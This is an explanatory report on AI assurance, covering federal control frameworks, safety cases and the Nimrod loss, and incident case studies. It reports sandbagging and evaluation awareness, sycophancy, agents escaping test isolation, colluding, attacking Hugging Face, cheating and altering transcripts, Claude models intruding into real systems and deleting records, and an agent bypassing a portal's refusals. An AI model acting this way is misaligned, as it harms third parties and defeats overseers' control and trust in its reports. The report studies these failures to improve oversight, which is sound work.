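| NIST's control overlays for AI | A tailored list of security controls, for agencies to document, test and monitor | No draft overlay on the project's page |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | A signed assessment, testing before use and ongoing monitoring, for high-impact uses only | In force, with the main deadline past |
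| FedRAMP's priority route for AI services | Repeated measurement of security indicators, with a written record | Part of the 20x pilot rules |
| The Pentagon's AI tailoring guide | An RMF package adapted to AI, with tests and monitoring of the controls | Published in 2025 |

An overlay is a set of changes to NIST's control catalogue for a particular kind of system. NIST plans five in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*: for assistants built on language models, models that make predictions, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after a presidential order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

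The overlays are at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models in January 2026. NIST (2026) was still asking readers which further controls to include.

The overlays would help the benefits agency protect the assistant, for example by controlling who can alter the model or its settings. NIST says they will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional aims of information security. The wrong answer about part-time work did not leak information, alter a record or interrupt the service, so the assistant could still give that answer after the agency had applied a finished overlay in full.

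### High-impact uses under M-25-21

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets out OMB's rules on agencies' own use of AI. The rules apply only to the functions of a system that rely on AI. Other policies cover the rest of the system, so an agency needs an ATO and, for some uses, must also follow the steps in the memorandum.

Those steps apply when a use is "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to a government programme. The agency must test the AI before deployment in conditions close to real use. It must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the likely harms and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk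 signs it.

After deployment, the agency must monitor for harm and for changes in the AI, its data or the setting where people use it. The memorandum's definition of a "significant modification" suits AI much better than NIST's test of a significant change. The memorandum's definition includes any update that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documents misleading. For example, a limit on answer length could meet that definition if it made the assistant omit exceptions.

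An agency that rents a model often cannot inspect it. M-25-21 allows such an agency to query the model and study its outputs, or to give test data to the supplier and receive the results. With the second method, the supplier could train the model to do well on the test data. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB encourages agencies to check for this.

M-25-21 requires a document, a test and continuing measurement. But it sets no pass mark and no interval for the measurement, and it requires monitoring tests only "where feasible". *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports a related gap that GAO found in March 2026. OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges in using AI that a panel of experts had named, and it did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that handle sensitive information.

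### Which uses count as high-impact

These duties might not apply to the claims assistant at all. It answers questions and clerks decide the claims, so the agency could argue that its output is not a principal basis for any decision, even though a claimant turned down a job because of it. That argument would be much weaker if the assistant recommended which claims to refuse. Having a clerk approve each recommendation would not by itself exempt the assistant, because under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

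Agencies have a motive to read the definition of high-impact AI narrowly. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 federal uses of AI and substantial differences in how many each agency calls high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

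Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices, or to stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared what agencies told reporters with their published inventories of AI uses. The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at one laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The change may have been correct, since a tool that drafts emails is seldom used to decide anyone's rights, but the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

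NASA told reporters that its one high-impact AI use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The completed fields do not show whether the monitoring would catch a model that had started to miss tumours.

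The memorandum also exempts a small, short pilot if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and it lets the officer waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, removed the requirement for independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although the laboratory did not class the tool as high-impact.

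### FedRAMP and the Pentagon

Under FedRAMP's 20x pilot rules, a provider normally hired an independent assessor, but FedRAMP could itself assess services it had chosen to prioritise, including AI services that met certain criteria. The indicators and the intervals between checks were the same for an AI service as for a storage service.

An agency can therefore learn within days that an administrator of the AI service is no longer protected by multi-factor authentication. The indicators would not show that the model had started to give worse answers about benefits. FedRAMP could hardly measure the quality of answers for every agency, because an error that matters to a benefits agency might be harmless to one that uses the same model to summarise meetings.

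In 2025, the Pentagon's chief information officer published an *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which adapts the RMF to the cybersecurity of AI systems. None of the ten tenets of the Pentagon's newer risk management construct is about AI models, and Carroll considers it an open question whether the construct will do much for advanced AI systems outside the cloud.

Congress has asked for an assessment that is closer to a test of how a model behaves. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the defence department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, including how well they perform. The framework is not due until 2027.

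### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrained its model every few months might always be under review. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

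A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible lung tumours on scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from two new makes of scanner. Under the protocol, each new version must find at least 94 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of scans with known diagnoses, and must raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of the healthy scans. Only a version that meets both limits can go to hospitals without another FDA review. If the company wanted the software to look for broken ribs as well, it would have to apply again, because the plan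 does not cover that use.

An official who authorises a pipeline also approves future changes in advance. The FDA's approval is narrower, because it covers only the changes in the plan, while a pipeline can release any update that stays within the agreed limits. The FDA's version also measures whether the software still finds tumours, which is what matters most to the patient. A pipeline's standard gates measure whether the software is secure, but a secure update can still make a model less accurate.

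The benefits agency could use the same method. It might agree with its authorising official that a new model version may go live if it answers at least 97 per cent of 500 benefit questions correctly, with no serious error on bank details. This would be harder than testing the tumour software, because each scan has one right diagnosis, while claimants ask questions in many different ways and the agency can test only a sample. The device company also decides when to retrain its own model, whereas the agency depends on a supplier. It would need a contract that stops the supplier from replacing the model before the agency has run its test.

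### Documents and monitoring in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires both documentation and monitoring for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its life. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to commit in writing to what it will measure. As with the FDA's plans, the provider can specify in advance, in the documentation, how a system that continues to learn after its release will change. Those changes do not count as substantial modifications, which require a new assessment.

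A single requirement can apply both before and after a model's release. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a limit on how far the rate of favourable decisions may differ between two groups, such as men and women. If the limit were 10 percentage points, a bank would check the model's predictions against it before release and its real decisions afterwards. The paper proposes writing such limits in OSCAL, NIST's format for security documents, so that the same file could control both checks.

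The lead author works for a company that makes software for this purpose. The researchers built only the part that runs before release and tested it on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 loan records. The software flagged a large disparity between age groups (a ratio of 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50) and automatically opened an entry in the plan of action.

A person still has to read such evidence, because an auditor who saw only the word "pass" would have no reason to question the results for men and women. The paper's list of results gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes the minimum of 0.80, but its breakdown by sex gives 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different subsets of the records.

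Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. A European benefits agency that bought a model in late 2026 to help decide claims could not yet rely on the Act to make the supplier monitor it.

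## How can an AI safety case be wrong about the system it describes?

Suppose the company that supplies the claims assistant's language model wants to release a new version to the public. It first writes a safety case to show that the model will not help criminals break into computer networks such as the benefits agency's. The company relies on an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful task. Its evidence is that the model failed in tests when the company's staff asked it to do the task.

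If the argument is sound, it covers every user, because even a determined criminal cannot get help that the model is unable to give. But the argument depends on several claims, any of which could be false.

### A short inability argument

| Part of the case | What the company writes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4 of the model, on the company's own website, for the next six months | A customer connects the model to hacking tools that the website does not offer |
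| Top claim | The model will not enable anyone to break into a well-defended network who could not have done so without it | Many real networks are not well defended |
| First sub-claim | The model could help only by finding a flaw in software, writing code to exploit it or running a whole attack | It could also write an email that tricks a clerk into giving away a password |
| Second sub-claim | The model cannot do any of these things well enough to matter | It does half the work, and a fairly skilled criminal finishes the job |
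| Evidence | The model failed to break into any of 40 simulated networks | The simulated networks ran newer software than most real ones |
| Assumptions | The testers got the best out of the model, and the model tried | Criminals find better instructions, or the model held back |

Forty failed attacks support the top claim only if the company can explain why a model that fails against simulated networks would also fail against real ones. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that a published template for the cyber version of the inability argument lacked this kind of explanation. The template offered evidence for the claim that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

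Forty tests are also too few to rule out a small chance of success. If the model could break into 2 per cent of networks like the simulated ones, it would have a 45 per cent chance of failing all 40 tests (0.98⁴⁰). A criminal who used it against 100 similar networks would have an 87 per cent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

The two assumptions in the last row are the hardest to check. Testers may miss an ability the model has if they write poor instructions, give it too little time or leave out a tool it needs. A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list both problems as open questions. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which promotes safety cases, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct one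 for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable models).

### Wrong at the start, wrong later, or written to order

Some safety cases are already wrong when they are signed. For example, the company might have tested the model's ability to break into networks only on those with up-to-date software, although many real networks run old software. Monitoring could expose the mistake if staff saw customers using the model to get into old servers. Monitoring would not help if customers ran the model on their own computers, because the company could not see what they did. It might also reveal the mistake too late, since the first sign could be a successful break-in.

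Other safety cases are right at first but become wrong when the developer updates the model, a customer adds a tool, or criminals share a better way of instructing the model. Monitoring works best for these cases. A script can compare the version and tools in use with those in the scope, and the company can repeat its 40 tests every month. Criminals' new methods are harder to spot, because no setting changes when somebody discovers one.

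A company may also write the case to justify a decision it has already made. If it announced the release date before testing began, the authors might look for evidence in favour of release and describe awkward results as minor. The case could then mislead even if every sentence in it were true. Monitoring could contradict a particular claim, but the same authors would probably choose what to monitor. To find out what they left out, an independent reviewer would have to read the discarded results and ask when the company made its decision.

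One case can go wrong in all of these ways, as a British military aircraft's did.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

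A duct carrying very hot air ran through a bay next to one of the fuel tanks. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and leaked into the bay, where the duct set it alight. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* states that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed. The danger was in the design, so an inspector looking for broken parts might have found nothing wrong.

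The safety case contained several false statements about this part of the aircraft. The manual describes them:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the bay | The bay had no such system |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation covered the duct and kept its surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
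| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

The first two statements were wrong from the start. Anyone who had looked inside the bay could have corrected the first, and any crew member who knew how the duct worked could have corrected the second. The statement about insulation might have been true of a new aircraft, but the Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years.

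Monitoring could have shown that the estimate for leaks was far too low, even on a generous reading in which each coupling leaks once in a million hours. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year and each aircraft had 300 couplings. Engineers would then expect about three leaks a year, whereas one a fortnight makes 26. The air force did not need new sensors to discover this, because its own records showed about 30 coupling leaks a year as early as 1988. But nobody had compared those records with the estimate, and using a safety performance indicator would have required someone to do so.

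### Open hazards and "paper safety"

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

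BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30 per cent "unclassified", meaning nobody had decided how serious they were. Hazard H73, a fire at the hot-air duct, was in both groups. In the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

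Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were writing down what they already knew. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that they had signed off the supposedly finished case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had taken no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

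He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Nobody can prove that, but hazard H73 gives him good grounds for it. H73 was already on the list, so the authors only had to find out how serious it was and deal with it.

He complained that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He said consultants produced long documents to justify their fees, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and told customers what they wanted to hear. One accident cannot show how common such cases were, but a former railway inspector had made a similar complaint at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He said auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

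### When a model recognises a test

Unlike an aircraft, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may accurately describe its behaviour in the test but not what it will do for customers.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the models these transcripts and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. A transcript scored higher the more often a model answered that it was a test.

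Suppose someone picks one test and one real conversation at random. A model that was guessing would give the test the higher score half the time, while the 12 models would do so between 76 and 89 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model tested from each of the three companies that keep their models closed (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) did better than that company's older ones.

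These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider unprompted whether a conversation is a test, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from a developer's own traffic. The choice of conversations affects the results considerably, because the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude as real use more readily than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

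There is also some evidence that models notice tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. So in at least some models, recognising a test affects the result.

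A safety case could mislead its reader if the model can detect tests. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of cases when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 20 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 8 per cent. If more training raises detection to 80 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 2 per cent. The developer would report a fourfold improvement, although the model would behave exactly as before with customers.

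The same problem applies to a September 2025 study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained models to reason about written rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Feakins and colleagues report that the training cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. How much of that improvement would carry over to real use depends partly on whether the trained models had also become better at spotting the tests.

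Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe, since it might misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. For an inability argument, the main worry is sandbagging, because a model that hides its skill at breaking into networks would produce the same 40 failures as a model without that skill.

Li and colleagues want developers to report, alongside each test's results, how easily a model can recognise it as a test. This would help a reviewer weigh the evidence but would not show what the model does in real use. Developers can also make tests more realistic. In one OpenAI method, they take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and have the new model write another. But Li and colleagues found that, even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages, its judgement of whether the conversation was real still depended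 on which company's model had written the original.

### The case starts too late

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without many of the methods behind it. In aerospace, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the aircraft is retired. Frontier AI researchers write mostly about the decision to release a finished model. Their argument then amounts to a claim that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and found too little to matter. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

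Starting the safety case earlier gives a developer more ways to reduce a danger. To reduce the risk that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, the developer could remove some of the relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for such help, and add safeguards for requests that still get through. It would then record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. If work on the case begins only when the model is finished, the people writing it can describe what was removed from the training data but can no longer ask for material to be removed.

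The criticism also applies to which harms a case covers. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether the same flaw in a model becomes a hazard only when its effects reach that size. The benefits agency could have a correct case with a threshold this high and still not know whether the assistant will give claimants bad advice.

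Harm can also happen before release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A safety case for releasing the finished model would not have covered this danger.

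A case for the training run would need different claims. The developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet while it trains, and support this with the results of attempts to get past the network controls. The developer would have to finish the case before the run began and stop the run if a control failed. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions made in training affect the model that customers later use. That is a good reason to connect the cases, but the developer still needs to justify the training run before there is a finished model to test.

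In the York proposal, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for two hazards, with arguments about development, release and later use, but they do not apply it to a real model. They also accept that many of the numerical methods used in other industries may not work for frontier AI. Their sketch is more complete than an argument based on final tests alone, but nobody has yet shown that it would catch more mistakes.

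### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

If a manager asks a team to show that a model is safe, the team will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has argued that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave similarly called them "self-fulfilling prophecies", because the people who wrote them argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risks.

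Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases, and called them "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended shorter documents, written by the armed forces themselves with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The equivalent people for the company's model might include security staff who deal with real break-ins. They would probably have noticed that the list of routes left out deceptive emails.

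Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risks instead of starting from the assumption of safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. Feakins and colleagues cite this rejection as a reason not to adopt risk cases for AI, but it is weak evidence about the method because the government was rejecting a change of name.

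Advocates of AI safety cases offer a more practical remedy for bias, which is to have someone attack the argument. In the process Buhl, Hilton and colleagues propose, the author sends the case to a red team, which looks for faults and can return it for more work. The decision-maker sees the case only after the red team approves it, and can also reject it.

Independent review can fail, as it did in the Nimrod case, where the advisory organisation approved reports that none of its staff had read. A red team therefore needs the time and skill to repeat some of the tests, and its members should not lose pay or promotion if they delay a release. These conditions are harder to arrange inside the company that wants to release the model, which is where Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful for now. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but would need the company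 to share its failed tests as well as its successful ones.

Authors can also list possible defeaters, reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence appears to support it. For the result of the 40 simulated attacks, the company could list poor instructions from the testers, unusual networks and a model that recognised the tests. It would then record what it had done about each one. To check for poor instructions, for example, it might train a copy of the model on successful attacks and run the tests again. If the copy broke into 15 of the networks, the original result would reflect the testers' instructions more than what a criminal could get from the model.

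A list of defeaters makes doubts harder to hide, but somebody still has to act on them. BAE Systems had recorded hazard H73 as open in its own reports, and the people responsible approved the safety case anyway. An AI developer could guard against this by agreeing, before testing begins, which defeaters would block the release if still open at the time of the decision.

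## Where have AI systems behaved differently from what was documented?

An inspector could have corrected the Nimrod's safety case by looking inside the aircraft. In the AI examples below, the false statements were about things that are harder to see, such as how accurate a model was on new patients or whether an agent could reach the internet. The developers had accuracy figures, rules for how a model should behave and test plans. They did not call these safety cases, but other people relied on them in much the same way.

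### A hospital model that missed two patients in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, offered a model that regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using it.

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic calculated the figure itself and published little about how the model worked.

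Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. They published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

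Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers were supposed to do. A different alert level would have changed the number of missed patients and false alarms, but not the AUC. Part of the gap probably arose because Epic's developers defined sepsis using billing codes, while Wong's team used clinical criteria. Epic's figure may have been correct for its own definition and still have misled a hospital that wanted to catch sepsis early.

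A second Michigan study, published in 2024, found another likely cause. The model drew on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. When the researchers counted only the scores given before doctors ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, the model ranked patients correctly just 53 per cent of the time.

In 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. It had changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the report. The 2021 results therefore do not describe the revised version. But the first patients in Wong's study entered hospital in December 2018, two and a half years before the results appeared, and the hospital already held the records needed for the test.

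### The flattering chatbot

In early 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, included a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, do both. Users posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas and supported people who said they had stopped taking their medicine.

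The update had passed OpenAI's checks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that automated tests went well and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the checks that could block a release tested for flattery, and OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions. By 27 April it had accepted that something was wrong. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

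The test results may all have been accurate, but none of them measured flattery. The live trial may even have favoured a flattering model, because many people enjoy praise and would rate such a model higher. OpenAI thought it had made a similar mistake in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This error lasted only days because millions of people could see it in ordinary conversations. When agents work inside a company's test environment, no customers see their errors or report them.

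### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do without them, which was safe only if the agents stayed inside the test environment.

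OpenAI described the intended design in a technical report in August. Each run had its own isolated environment, and agents could fetch approved software through an internal service without contacting the internet directly. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

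Both kinds of isolation had already failed in May, during training. OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
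| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but the environment still did not isolate the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not yet understood what the message exchange and the internet access meant for containment. The monitoring tools raised alerts, so the incident was partly a failure to act on them, as at the personnel office in 2014. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before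 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the technical report.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its own AI helped with both the detection and the investigation. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. This was 55 days after agents had first got onto the internet.

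The test plan contained another mistake. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which were impossible as set. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

A public paper on ExploitGym misled the agents. They concluded from it that the scoring software would check how they had found an answer, as well as whether it was right, but OpenAI's internal version did not check how. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past the check they expected.

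Agents had also altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, although each change the researchers saw was small. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scoring software, not people. An assessor who relied on those transcripts would still have read a partly false account of what the agents did.

The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the dates of the earlier warnings come only from the company.

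### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, the written instructions told a Claude model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the test machines could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about how to set it up.

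Three models got into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete fictional exercises. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database of real customer or business records. Anthropic first reported several hundred rows of data, and later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the second day. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the problem sooner by checking every internet route before the tests or watching the logs during them.

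In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a group of tests that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, so three months was an underestimate. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. Its later assessment was more critical of the models. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its test and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual pieces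 of the original evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the model tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. The model's error was to treat real systems as a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness.

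Closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm, but it would not have corrected Anthropic's view of its models. The company had reported milder forms of this behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, but its pre-release checks had not revealed anything this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted limits.

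The evidence about individual models is thin. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. When researchers reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent used the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where researchers look up totals such as spending on a type of treatment. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got round the refusals and read files that were not public.

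OpenAI has described this test only in outline, so identifying the assumption that failed requires some inference. The company evidently expected the agent to use what the websites offered and to accept a refusal. It later admitted that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government had also relied on the portal to give the public only public figures, and that limit failed.

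Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August it had recorded the Medicare case. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. It said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

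The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent entered. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September, and he announced it five days later.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The portal was an old system, separate from Medicare's main records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that ministers considered the impact minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

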